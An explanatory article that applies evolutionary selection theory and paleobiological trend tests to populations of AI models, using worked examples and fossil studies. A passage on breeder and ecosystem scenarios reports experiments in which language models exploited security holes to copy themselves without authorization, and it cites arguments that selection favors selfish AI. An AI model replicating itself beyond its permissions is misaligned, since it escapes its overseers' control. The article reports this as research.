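# Does selection among AI systems favor greater capability or value?

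## What does it mean for AI systems to be under selection?

Selection happens in a population when some variants leave more copies than others because of traits that the copies inherit. Biologists developed the theory for living things, but it doesn't depend on genes, and people have long applied it to machines. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich trace this practice to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world".

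Today the idea of selection among AI systems comes up mostly in discussions of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and of AI agents, which are language models connected to software tools so they can carry out multi-step tasks. Developers release many versions of these systems. Users adopt some and ignore others, engineers build new versions from the popular ones, and companies retire the rest. Different writers have inferred from this that AI systems will become more capable, more independent, morally better or more ruthless. The last two predictions conflict, so competition alone cannot establish both.

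### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual test for whether selection is at work comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals differ in form, physiology and behavior (variation). Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness, or differential propagation where nothing gives birth). Parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to later generations (heredity). While all three principles hold, the population will evolve.

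Lewontin's principles don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so cultural inheritance would do as well as genes. They don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Two AI models can therefore be under selection while the market for both is growing, as long as people copy one of them faster because of some trait it passes on. The principles also don't specify what causes the difference in copying, and Boudry and Friederich point out that they hold just as well when an intelligent designer produces the variants and an intelligent breeder chooses which ones reproduce.

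Boudry and Friederich call Lewontin's conditions a minimal definition, which populations can satisfy to varying degrees. In textbook Darwinian evolution, variations are mostly small, and offspring inherit from one or two parents. AI developers often borrow ideas from rival lineages, and sometimes they replace a whole design in one step. A population of AI systems can therefore meet Lewontin's conditions and still behave very differently from a population of finches. If a population meets the conditions, we can infer that selection is operating, but very little about which traits will spread.

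### What gets copied, and who chooses

Lewontin thought the principles of natural selection could apply to molecules, cells, organisms, populations and species. In AI, too, several things could be the unit that varies and gets copied.

The smallest unit of selection is the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built a population in which agents could inherit nothing else. Twenty agents, all running the same language model, answered arithmetic questions under different prompts. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The rewording provided variation, the copying provided heredity, and the bankruptcies provided differential propagation. A market rule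 determined which prompts survived in this simulation, but in ordinary use the people who run the agents more often make that choice. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models this with 512 users who choose a model and a general direction for their AI assistants, and the less successful users tend to imitate the more successful ones.

A training procedure can also be the selector. Pilgrim and colleagues mention PromptBreeder and EvoPrompt, programs that automatically breed prompts and keep those that do best at a given task. Ordinary neural network training is a less clear case because it repeatedly adjusts one set of weights (the numbers that determine the network's behavior). There are no rival networks to choose among unless the developers train several and keep the best.

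Fine-tuned models are one level up. Developers make them by training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, records which model came from which. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these records to draw family trees from 1.86 million models. One IBM base model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, but only two of its eighteen direct children had descendants of their own. To measure heredity, Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptive tags on each model's page, such as its license, language and task. Fine-tuned relatives had more similar tags than random pairs did. Tags are only a rough measure of behavior, though, since a fine-tuned model can keep its parent's tags and act quite differently.

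*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) tracked a more concrete trait through the same data, the ability to work with images as well as text. The trait was strongly heritable. When the parent was a vision-language model, 65.9% of its fine-tuned children were too, compared with 0.218% (50 of 22,928) when the parent only generated text. Some parents also had far more descendants than others. A single model accounted for 28.2% of all recorded fine-tuning from one vision-language model to another, and the top three accounted for 48.9%. This inequality amounts to selection only if a heritable trait caused it. A model may also have many descendants because it came out early or because a large company promoted it.

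Whole model families also compete. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), a family reproduces through fine-tuning, distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an older one) and the training of a next generation. Developers decide which families get a successor, taking into account what customers use. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that even a model trained from scratch, with no copied weights, inherits from its predecessors, because its developers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. This kind of descent is hard to trace. About 60% of the vision-language models in Cebrian's data had no recorded parent, although many such models reuse an older text model as a component.

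Finally, developers themselves can be under selection. Boudry and Friederich accept that many markets meet Lewontin's conditions because products differ, most of them descend from earlier products, and consumers' purchases determine which lines continue. Practices such as training methods and product designs spread between firms, often by imitation. Hendrycks gives the example of competitors copying TikTok's short clips. Regulators can select among both firms and model families, since a ban or a licensing rule can stop the copying of a system that customers would have kept.

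Selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Lewontin described a mutant particle in the fungus *Aspergillus* that multiplies at the expense of the normal particle inside the cell. Selection among particles favors the mutant, but selection among fungi favors the normal type because a fungus with only mutant particles dies. Something similar could happen in a company that runs thousands of agents. A prompt might spread inside the company because it makes agents cheaper to run, even though their worse answers drive customers to a rival. Anyone who claims that selection favors some trait in AI should therefore say at which level.

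### Breeders and ecosystems

We also need to specify who controls the copying. In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two cases. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as they do with livestock. In an ecosystem scenario, AI systems reproduce without human control and selection arises from their environment.

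Boudry and Friederich make nearly the same distinction using the words "domesticated" and "feral", and they consider the AI systems developed so far domesticated. They add that domesticated systems are not necessarily safe. If an army selects AI systems for lethality, those systems are still domesticated because humans decide which ones to copy.

The boundary may also shift. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* contrasts AI with farm animals, which were bred for traits that did not affect breeders' control over them. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may weaken their control as it grows. In the later *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which language models exploited security holes to copy themselves without authorization. They do not regard this behavior as a product of evolution,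 but they say it would allow the ecosystem scenario to begin. Where that scenario begins is unsettled, and Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

### The Price equation

Suppose that the average AI model gets better at some test from one year to the next. Selection might be responsible, or engineers might simply have improved every model, popular or not. An equation that George Price published in the early 1970s separates the two. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, lightly simplified, it reads:

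Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the trait, such as a test score, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from parents to offspring. Relative fitness, w, is the number of copies a parent leaves divided by the average number. Δz is the difference between a parent and its own offspring, and E means the average over all parents.

The derivation starts with the offspring's average score, E(w(z + Δz)), in which a parent with twice as many copies counts twice as much. Subtracting the parents' average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Relative fitness averages 1 by definition, so E(wz) − E(z) is the covariance of fitness and score.

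The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when higher-scoring parents leave more copies, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when all parents score the same. The second term, the transmission term, covers every systematic difference between parents and their offspring, which is called a transmission bias. For AI systems, this term includes most of what engineers do to a model before releasing the next version.

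In one example, three models start out equally common. The weakest is the cheapest to run and leaves the most copies. Engineers then raise every descendant's score by 15 points.

| Model | Score | Copies | Relative fitness | Score of each descendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 3 | 1.5 | 55 |
| B | 60 | 2 | 1.0 | 75 |
| C | 80 | 1 | 0.5 | 95 |

The parents average 60. If the copies had been exact, the six descendants would have averaged (3 × 40 + 2 × 60 + 1 × 80) / 6, or 53.3, so the selection term is −6.7. The transmission term is +15. The total change is therefore +8.3, and the descendants average 68.3.

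An observer who saw only the two averages would find models improving under competition, and might well credit the competition. In fact competition was dragging the score down, and the engineers more than made up for it. A rising average therefore does not show that selection favors capability. (Whether a rise reflects a bias toward increase across most lineages, or only a spread away from a minimum, is yet another question.)

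The result also depends on which model's descendants the engineers improve. If they had added 15 points only to the single descendant of model C, the transmission term would have been 2.5, too small to offset selection, and the average would have fallen by 4.2.

There are reasons to expect a large transmission term in AI. Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. This happens when separate developers keep making the same changes, and random copying errors would not produce it. The tags in their data drifted toward English-only support, shorter documentation and more permissive licenses, and the researchers suggest market demand and developers' habits as causes. Those pressures could act entirely through the changes developers make to each new model, even if English-only models left no more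 descendants than others.

Pilgrim and colleagues guarded against this confusion with a neutral condition, in which they removed agents at random and copied random survivors. Average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant and may have been chance. But without that comparison, a reader could easily have credited selection with all of the improvement in a market that rewarded accuracy.

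The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it does not forecast anything. Gardner reports that critics have compared it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team, and replies that it is useful because it defines selection precisely. Predicting next year's models would require further assumptions about how people choose and modify them.

### Fitness, capability and value

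If each copy in the three-model example inherits its parent's rate of copying, and engineers play no part, the average number of copies per model rises from 2 to 2.33 in one generation while the average score falls. Selection has made the population fitter but less capable. This is possible because fitness is only the number of copies or descendants a variant leaves, whatever its quality, while capability is how well a system performs on a stated range of tasks.

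Even fitness is not guaranteed to rise when copying is inexact. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) treats fitness as the computing resources that humans allocate to a program's descendants. When Price's equation is applied to fitness itself, the selection term is never negative, but the transmission term can be, and it may outweigh the selection term.

Pilgrim and colleagues showed with real language models that fitness and capability can diverge. One of their markets charged agents for each token they wrote (a token is a word or part of one) and did not penalize wrong answers. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because prompts that kept agents from writing out their working saved money but also led to mistakes. According to Hendrycks, fitness and capability can also diverge because a product that only appears useful can win users just as a useful one does.

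Value, in the sense of moral worth, is distinct from both capability and how widely a system spreads. It can belong to a system's conduct or to the future the system helps bring about. A program that excels at defrauding pensioners is highly capable and may spread widely among criminals, but neither fact makes it morally better.

With these terms apart, the four common predictions become four different claims. Each says that a particular trait goes together with leaving more copies, and each could hold in one environment or at one level and fail in another:

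- Selection favors more capable systems, those that perform better across a stated range of tasks.
- Selection favors more agentic systems, those that can pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction.
- Selection favors morally better systems, whether in how they behave or in the future they help to create.
- Selection favors more selfish systems, which increase their own propagation at others' expense, whether or not they intend anything; this is the claim Hendrycks defends and Boudry and Friederich dispute.

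## How can a driven trend be told from diffusion away from a lower bound?

The Price equation divides a rise in the average between selection and changes made in copying or redesign. It doesn't show how widely lineages share in the rise. If a population starts at the lowest value its members can have, any spreading will raise the average, even when individual lineages go down as often as they go up. Paleobiologists, who study evolution through fossils, ran into this problem with body size and complexity and developed several ways to detect it.

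A rise produced by diffusion away from a lower bound is a passive trend. In a driven trend, most lineages are biased toward increase, including those already far above the bound.

Whether a trend is driven or passive affects what we can predict. In 1994 the paleobiologist Daniel McShea used primate intelligence as an example. If a bias toward greater intelligence acts on most primate lineages, we can expect even a very intelligent species to become more intelligent. If the trend is passive, a species as far from the lower end as ours is just as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it, if it changes at all. Turner (2013), in *Contingency and the Explanation of Macroevolutionary Trends*, suggests that passive trends are also more contingent, meaning that history could more easily have gone another way.

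### From Cope's rule to the drunkard's walk

Cope's rule holds that most groups of animals evolve toward larger bodies. In 1973 Steven Stanley proposed an explanation that doesn't require any general advantage to being large. In his account, a population evolves toward the best body size for its way of life, whether that is larger or smaller than its current size. New groups tend to start out smaller than that optimum, because large species need specialized bodies to support their size and are therefore unlikely to found new groups. Most of the sizes open to a young group are thus larger than its starting size, so its average size rises as it diversifies.

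Sometimes the bound is easy to state. Raia and colleagues (2012) give the example of mammals, whose body mass seems to have a lower limit of about 2 grams. For a commercial chatbot, the bound might be the worst performance that anyone would put up with.

Stephen Jay Gould generalized the argument in *Trends as changes in variance* (1988). He argued that biologists misread many trends because they look at extreme values and averages when the spread is what has changed. One of his examples was the disappearance of baseball players who get a hit in 40% of their attempts over a season. Gould argued that play had improved and the differences between players had shrunk, which pulled in both ends of the distribution. The best performance in a population can therefore fall while the general standard rises, and it can also rise while most of the population stays the same.

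In *Full House* (1996), Gould compared the history of complexity to a drunkard staggering along a pavement between the wall of a bar and the gutter. Each stagger is as likely to go toward the wall as away from it. But the drunkard can't pass through the wall, so he eventually ends up in the gutter without ever having headed there. A critical review, *The "Drunkard's Walk" Theory of Complexity*, objected that Gould was trying to deny any significant role to general improvement in evolution. The model only shows what we would see if there were no general bias, so settling the dispute requires checking whether the record looks different.

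McShea's 1994 paper provided the terms and the tests for distinguishing driven trends from passive ones. In a passive system, "the mean increases because change in one direction is blocked by a boundary" (McShea's definition, quoted in Mix 2022, *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation*). In a driven system, a force acts on lineages throughout the range. Mix objects to these terms because evolution has no goal and the processes behind a "passive" trend are active. Mix prefers to ask whether change is consistently biased, and the terms are best understood that way here.

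### A thousand lineages

*Metazoan Complexity and Evolution* (McShea, 1996) briefly describes a computer model that McShea used to explore the difference. At each time step, every lineage has fixed probabilities of becoming more complex, becoming less complex, splitting in two or going extinct. If there is a lower bound, the program cancels any change that would take a lineage below it.

In a simpler version without splitting or extinction, 1,000 lineages start at zero, the lower bound, and each moves one step up or down at a time with equal chance. A lineage at zero stays there if its next step would be down. After 100 steps, the average is 7.5 and the best lineage is at about 34. After 400 steps, the average is 15.5 and the best lineage is at about 68. (If lineages at zero bounced upward instead of staying put, the averages would be 8.0 and 15.9.) The best score varies by several steps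 from run to run but always climbs a long way, even though lineages above the bound have no tendency to rise.

For comparison, we can give the lineages a bias and leave everything else the same. The lowest and highest values are typical for a population of 1,000.

| Chance of stepping up | Average, step 100 | Average, step 400 | Lowest, step 400 | Highest, step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 15.5 | 0 | about 68 |
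| 55% | 13.8 | 44 | usually 0 or 1 | about 106 |
| 60% | 22 | 82 | about 20 | about 144 |

With no bias, the spread grows with the square root of time, so four times as many steps roughly double both the average and the maximum. With a steady bias, the average eventually grows in proportion to time, and in the 60% case it nearly quadruples. This difference is a useful hint only when lineages keep changing at the same pace, and they often don't.

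Someone who tracked only the record score in the unbiased population would see it rise repeatedly. But at step 400, about 40 of the 1,000 lineages would still be at zero, and most of the others would be closer to zero than to the leader. A hundred steps later, the leader would be as likely to have a lower score as a higher one.

The record also depends on the number of lineages. With 10,000 of them instead of 1,000, the best score at step 400 would be about 80 instead of 68, though no lineage behaves any differently. A growing population can therefore set new records simply because it contains more lineages.

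The biased populations also have a lower bound, which raises their averages slightly. A 55% chance of stepping up would by itself bring the average lineage to 40 after 400 steps. The bound adds about 4 more by canceling some of the downward steps early on. A trend can therefore be mostly driven and still owe part of its rise to a lower bound.

### The test of the minimum

The easiest test is to compare the lowest value in the population at the start and end of a period in which the number of lineages grows or at least holds steady. In a passive trend, some lineages remain at or near the bound, so the minimum stays where it was as the average and maximum rise. A bias strong enough to lift nearly every lineage will raise the minimum as well.

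In the 60% population, the lowest lineage is at about 20 by step 400, which reveals the bias. In the 55% population, the average at that step is almost three times what it would be without a bias, but the lowest lineage is usually still at 0 or 1, because a few of the 1,000 lineages have by chance taken enough downward steps to cancel out the weak bias. By step 1,000 the lowest lineage is usually at ten or more, but a researcher whose record stopped at step 400 would see a stable minimum and could easily conclude that the trend was passive.

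McShea therefore treats a rising minimum as good evidence of a driven trend, but a stable minimum as compatible with either kind of trend. A stable minimum can also be misleading if a strong bias acts only occasionally, for example when a major new group arises. McShea still counts the result as driven on the largest scale, even if simple forms such as bacteria persist throughout.

A rising minimum is weak evidence of a drive when the number of lineages is shrinking, and McShea limits the test to populations whose diversity is increasing. Suppose a catastrophe wipes out 990 of the 1,000 unbiased lineages at step 400, choosing them at random. The lowest survivor will typically be at about 2, because ten lineages are unlikely to include one at the bottom. The highest will be at about 37, down from 68, and the expected average will be unchanged.

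Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, applies the same idea to many groups at once by plotting the change in each group's maximum against the change in its minimum. A group shifted upward as a whole if both rose, but only widened its range if the maximum rose while the minimum fell. The plot works even for groups with too few species for a statistical model, although a small group's extremes depend heavily on which species happen to be in it.

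The maximum should keep rising as a group diversifies, whether the trend is passive or driven, so McShea takes a maximum that levels off during diversification as a sign of an upper limit. If there are both lower and upper limits and no directional bias, the lineages eventually fill the range between them and the trend stops.

### Comparing ancestors with descendants

A more direct approach is to pair each ancestor with a descendant and count how many descendants are higher and how many are lower. Increases should outnumber decreases if the trend is driven, while the two should be about equally common if it is passive.

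Comparing ancestors with their descendants only works if the ancestors are far from the lower bound. In the unbiased population, a lineage that starts at zero has a 92% chance of being higher 100 steps later and an 8% chance of being back at zero, and it cannot be lower. A researcher who collected such pairs would find increases in most of them and infer a powerful drive, even though increases outnumber decreases only because of the bound. A lineage that starts at 40 is higher after 100 steps 46% of the time, lower 46% of the time and unchanged in the remaining 8%. Gregory's *Evolutionary Trends* (2008) makes the same point with a diagram of a family tree. Most descendants of a very simple early species will be more complex than it was, whether or not the trend is driven, so the informative comparisons begin with a later ancestor of intermediate complexity.

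How far an ancestor must be from the lower bound for its descendants to avoid it depends on how long the lineages have been changing. Over 100 unit steps, an unbiased lineage typically ends up about 10 units from where it started, so an ancestor 40 units above the bound almost never has descendants that touch it. Over 10,000 steps, the typical distance is 100 units, and the same ancestor would be much too close.

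When the ancestors are well above the minimum, this test can detect the weak drive that is otherwise hard to see near the minimum. With a 55% chance of stepping up, a lineage that starts at 40 is higher after 100 steps in about 82% of cases and lower in only 13%. A few dozen independent pairs would show this clearly. If the pairs are only one step apart, however, we would expect 55 increases and 45 decreases in a hundred, a difference that chance could easily produce. With around 400 such pairs, the expected excess of increases over decreases reaches twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

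The trouble with fossils is that researchers can rarely say which species descended from which. They often pair earlier and later species in the same genus, or reconstruct a family tree and estimate what the ancestors were like. Estimates that use only living species are especially unreliable when there has been a trend, since the whole group may have moved away from its starting point. (Developers who record which model they fine-tuned give researchers a much better starting point than fossils do.)

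McShea also used comparisons like these to test whether a trend exists at all. They can detect only a driven trend, because in a passive one increases and decreases are balanced far from the bound. So finding no bias doesn't show that the average stayed the same.

### Skewness in subclades

Researchers with data from only one point in time can use the subclade test. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, and a subclade is a smaller branch within it. The test uses skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is. Skewness is positive when a distribution has a long tail to the right and zero when it is symmetrical.

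The procedure is to check that the whole clade is skewed to the right, then see whether subclades well above the lower bound are skewed too. If the lower bound caused the overall skew, those subclades should be roughly symmetrical, but if the cause acts on lineages everywhere, they should also be skewed.

In the unbiased population at step 400, the whole distribution has a skewness of about 1, because the lineages pile up near zero and thin out toward 68. But if one lineage at 40 had split into many, and each had changed independently for 100 steps, the descendants would be spread symmetrically around 40. A driven trend would pass the same test if lineages everywhere made small moves in both directions and, very occasionally, a large leap upward, because every subclade would then tend to have its own long right-hand tail.

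The test can't be used when the overall distribution isn't skewed, which can happen even when a trend is strongly driven. By step 400, the lineages in the 60% population form a nearly symmetrical hump around 82, because unit steps with a constant bias shift the whole distribution without stretching one side much. A skewed subclade also doesn't have to be driven, since it may have reached a boundary of its own.

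Real trends can mix both kinds of process, so Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a division of the total skewness into three parts. The algebra of such a division is short. Let M be the average of the whole clade. For each subclade i, let p be its share of the species, m its average, v its variance (the average squared distance from m) and s its average cubed distance from m. The average cubed distance of all the species from M is then:

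Σ pᵢ(mᵢ − M)³ + Σ pᵢsᵢ + 3 Σ pᵢvᵢ(mᵢ − M)

This comes from writing each species' distance from M as its distance from its subclade's average plus that average's distance from M, then cubing the sum. One of the resulting terms disappears because distances from a subclade's average sum to zero. Dividing the remaining terms by the cube of the overall standard deviation gives the skewness.

The sum on the left measures skewness between subclades, which arises when their averages are spread out unevenly. The middle sum measures skewness within subclades, which the subclade test treats as a sign of a driven trend. The sum on the right is positive when subclades with higher averages are also more variable, and Wang identified this as a new type of passive trend.

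A small example shows why differences in variance between subclades need their own term. Take two symmetrical subclades of equal size, one with a mean of 10 and a variance of 4, the other with a mean of 30 and a variance of 100. The difference between their means adds no skewness, because both are equally far from the overall mean of 20. The combined distribution still has a skewness of about 0.77, entirely because the upper group is more spread out. An analyst who saw only the long upper tail might look for a force that pulled lineages upward.

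### Fitting a random walk

We can also estimate the bias itself. Gene Hunt's *Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution* (2006) gives a method for doing this from a series of measurements of one lineage. It models the lineage's changes as a random walk whose steps come from a distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The mean μ is the bias, and σ² measures how much the steps vary. After T steps, the expected change is Tμ and the variance of the change is Tσ².

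In the simulation, a step has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 when the chance of stepping up is 50%. At 55%, the mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.99. At 60%, the mean is 0.2 and the variance is 0.96.

With real specimens, the averages at both ends of an interval contain sampling error, so the model has to allow for it. As Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, sets out Hunt's formula, the observed change follows a normal distribution with mean Tμ and variance

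Tσ² + V_A/n_A + V_D/n_D

where V_A and V_D are the variances among individuals in the ancestral and descendant samples, and n_A and n_D are the numbers of individuals measured. The researcher looks for the values of μ and σ² that make the whole series of observed changes most probable. The next step is to compare this directional model with an unbiased walk, in which μ is fixed at zero, and with stasis, in which the trait fluctuates around a constant value. Since the directional model has an extra adjustable number, it has to fit noticeably better before anyone should prefer it.

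That comparison matters because unbiased random walks can look like driven trends. In *Random walk and the existence of evolutionary rates*, Bookstein (1987) pointed out that they reproduce the jumps, trends and irregular cycles that people find compelling in the fossil record. He argued that nobody should speak of a rate of evolution before rejecting the unbiased walk. A single lineage that takes 400 unbiased unit steps, well away from any bound, finishes more than 20 units from its starting point about three times in ten, and many of these paths would look like trends on a chart.

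Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, describe how a weak but persistent bias looks like noise at a fine time scale and like a trend at a coarse one. The expected change grows with the number of steps T, while the typical random deviation grows with the square root of T, so the trend emerges around the point where the two are equal, T = σ²/μ². This is 24 steps for the 60% population and 99 for the 55% population. Frequent reversals in a short record therefore don't rule out a driven trend.

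Sparse data make the estimates harder to trust. Ergon simulated lineages with a mean step of 0.1 and a step variance of 0.1, and sampled each one ten times over 1,000 steps. With measurement errors as large as those in real fossil data, the estimated mean step still averaged about 0.1. The variance estimates were much worse, and in 397 of 1,000 runs they were negative, which is impossible for a variance. The usual remedy is to set a negative estimate to zero. The fitted model then describes a lineage that moves steadily in one direction, and it treats every departure from that line as measurement error. The same thing happened in all four real cases Ergon examined.

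In another of Ergon's simulations, the mean step was still 0.1 but the step variance was 10. One lineage seemed to rise steadily and another seemed to fall, though both had the same upward bias. After 1,000 steps, the expected rise and the standard deviation are both 100, so about one lineage in six will finish below where it started. A researcher who looks at only one lineage can misjudge even the direction of the bias, so it helps to look at many before calling a trend driven.

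The model also requires the time between samples, which can be hard to establish. In limestone, according to *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* (2024), the time between successive samples can range from less than a thousand years to more than half a million, even if the samples are evenly spaced in the rock. Treating them as equally spaced in time can distort the apparent pattern of change.

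### What can lie behind a driven trend

None of these methods identifies a cause, and their results depend on which lineages we group together. *Evolutionary Trends* illustrates how a trend can be driven on a large scale and passive on a smaller one. If new groups keep arising with higher floors and the old groups die out, the minimum for the whole clade rises, even though lineages within each group only spread away from that group's floor. The reverse can happen if some groups have a consistent bias upward and others a consistent bias downward, while the clade as a whole only spreads out above a lower bound. It therefore makes little sense to call a trend driven without specifying the lineages and the period.

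Sometimes a trend comes from a bias in which lineages survive. Suppose each lineage is equally likely to step up or down, but low-scoring lineages go extinct more often. The average will rise, and so may the minimum, without any tendency to increase within lineages. *Cope's Rule in a modular organism*, a study of colonial marine animals called bryozoans, separates three routes to larger size: starting from a small ancestor, selection among individuals, and differences in how often large and small species split or die out. Comparing ancestors with their descendants can help tell these apart, because differences in extinction need not produce more increases than decreases within lineages. But if low-scoring descendants disappear before anyone records them, they will be missing from the comparison, and lineages will appear to be biased toward increases even if they aren't.

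The bias can also come from transmission. In the earlier example of three AI models, engineers improved every descendant, so all the descendants score higher than their parents and the minimum rises from 40 to 55. By both tests the rise is driven, even though selection was lowering the average. Similar biases can arise in biology when development makes some changes easier than others, or when a lost feature is too complicated to regain. *Evolutionary Trends* lists such biases in the origin of new species as a possible source of a trend.

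Selection can produce a passive trend by eliminating everything below a certain minimum and favoring neither direction above it. Selection then sets the lower bound, and diffusion away from it produces the trend. A trend may also arise without any selection. McShea and Brandon (2010), in *Biology's First Law*, argue that diversity and complexity tend to increase in the absence of any force, because heritable differences accumulate unless something removes them. If they are right, rising complexity alone is very weak evidence that complexity is useful.

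Even when selection produces a driven trend, it may not favor the trait we measured. Larger animals usually take longer to reproduce, so a drive toward large bodies will also lengthen generations, and every test applied to generation length will detect a drive. A biologist might then conclude that slow reproduction is an advantage, when it is only correlated with large size and may even be a disadvantage.

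For similar reasons, the size of a trend is a poor measure of the strength of selection. Mix argues that a trend too large for an unbiased walk is evidence that selection occurred, but that chance may have amplified or dampened its effect. The size of a trend also depends on how much the population varies. Suppose every extra point on a test raises a model's relative fitness by 0.01. If the scores in a population are 40, 60 and 80, the selection term of the Price equation is 2.7 points per generation. If the scores are 55, 60 and 65, it is less than 0.2, even though users reward each extra point just as much.

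## Which trends in fossils and evolving programs were driven?

Paleobiologists have tested body size for trends more often than any other trait, because they can estimate it from a shell or a tooth. Three large studies, of molluscs, mammals and marine animals as a whole, differ on whether it tends to increase.

### Body size

Increases and decreases in size were about equally common in the Cretaceous molluscs that David Jablonski studied in 1997. According to the Hooper Museum's *Upper limb of an Expanding Size Range*, Jablonski tracked the sizes of the smallest and largest species in each of 191 lineages of bivalves (such as clams) and gastropods (such as snails) over 16 million years. Both got larger in 27–30% of the lineages and both got smaller in 26%. In 25–28%, the largest species got larger while the smallest got smaller.

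Lineages with only one species at the start and one at the end distort these figures, because that one species is both the smallest and the largest, so the minimum and maximum sizes have to rise or fall together. When Jablonski left these lineages out, a widening size range became the most common pattern, at 39% for bivalves and 40% for gastropods, and increases still did not outnumber decreases. Someone who tracked only the largest species would have seen growth in more than half of the full set of lineages and might have mistaken it for Cope's rule.

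North American mammals, by contrast, tended to be larger than older species in the same genus. In *Cope's Rule and the Dynamics of Body Mass Evolution* (1998), Alroy estimated the body masses of 1,534 fossil species from their teeth and paired 779 of them with an older species in the same genus. The younger species was larger in 442 pairs, or 56.7%, and was 9.1% heavier on average. Some of the older species were surely not the real ancestors, but wrong pairings should pull the average difference toward zero. When Alroy re-paired the species at random 10,000 times, keeping the typical gaps in age and size the same, the average difference fell to about a quarter of its real value.

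This bias is large enough to explain the overall rise. The two species in a pair first appeared 2.62 million years apart on average, so a gain of 9.1% per pair is 0.033 natural-log units per million years. The average for the whole fauna rose by 0.039 units per million years, and the difference is within the margin of error.

A single lineage would hardly have shown the trend, though. Alroy's test statistic implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.76 log units, roughly a doubling or halving, around a mean of only 0.087. By the rule T = σ²/μ², the bias would match the noise only after about 75 steps. That is nearly 200 million years, three times as long as mammals have had since the dinosaurs died out. (Wrong pairings add to the scatter, so the true figure may be lower.)

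The smallest mammals stayed as small as ever, so testing whether the minimum rose would have missed the trend too. Alroy found that the bias was close to zero among small species and grew with body mass. One fitted curve peaked at about 75 kg, where a younger species was on average 26% heavier than an older one, but it didn't fit significantly better than a straight line.

The bias within lineages doesn't account for all of the increase in body size. The mammals in Alroy's data averaged 150 g in the last million years before the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, and 1.01 kg in the first million years after it. At its usual pace, the trend would have taken almost 50 million years to produce that increase. Alroy suggests that the loss of the dinosaurs and other large land animals opened up ways of life that required larger bodies.

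Growth can also be confined to part of a group's history. According to *Evolutionary Trends*, horses didn't change significantly in size for the first 35 million years of their 55-million-year history. Then some lineages grew, some stayed the same and some shrank. Museums nevertheless long displayed horses as a steady progression from small to large. If the only surviving horse were the dwarf *Nannippus* instead of the modern genus *Equus*, the trend would be much less obvious.

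The largest dataset covers 17,208 genera of marine animals over 542 million years. Heim, Knope and colleagues (2015), in *Cope's Rule In The Evolution Of Marine Animals*, found that average body volume rose by a factor of 150. The maximum rose more than 100,000-fold, while the minimum fell by less than a factor of ten.

The maximum size could rise and the minimum fall simply because sizes had spread out, so the team compared the fossil record with simulations. Team member Jonathan Payne described the simulations in The Christian Science Monitor's *When it comes to evolution, bigger really is better*. In each interval, a simulated genus could survive, survive and produce an offspring genus of slightly different size, or go extinct. The team ran this process about 10,000 times to see how sizes would change with no bias, with no bias but a lower bound on size, and with a bias toward larger size.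 Unbiased change from a small starting size could not reproduce the fossil record.

But most of the increase came from differences among classes, the broad divisions of the animal kingdom. Classes with larger animals diversified more, and Heim and colleagues conclude that the pattern isn't just the cumulative effect of widespread selection for size within populations. Suppose there are ten genera of clams and ten of larger fish, and none of them ever changes size. If the fish multiply to thirty genera while the clams stay at ten, average size still rises. The bias is real, but it is in which branches multiply, so much of the marine rise may not be driven in McShea's sense.

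### What counts as complexity

Complexity is harder to measure than size. McShea defines it narrowly, as the number of different kinds of parts in a system or of different interactions among them. By this definition, a wrecked car is as complex as a working one, so researchers can test whether complexity goes together with function instead of assuming that it does. The definition also provides no single scale, since a trilobite might have fewer kinds of parts than a human but more kinds of interaction among them.

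An apparent trend can depend on how closely biologists have studied different animals. One dataset that McShea reviews suggests that the maximum number of cell types in any animal has risen for more than half a billion years, with humans near the top. But biologists have studied vertebrate cells, especially human cells, far more intensively than those of other animals, so they have probably distinguished more types in vertebrates. McShea thinks the data also fit an early burst of new cell types, with little change in the maximum since.

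### Backbones, sutures and limbs

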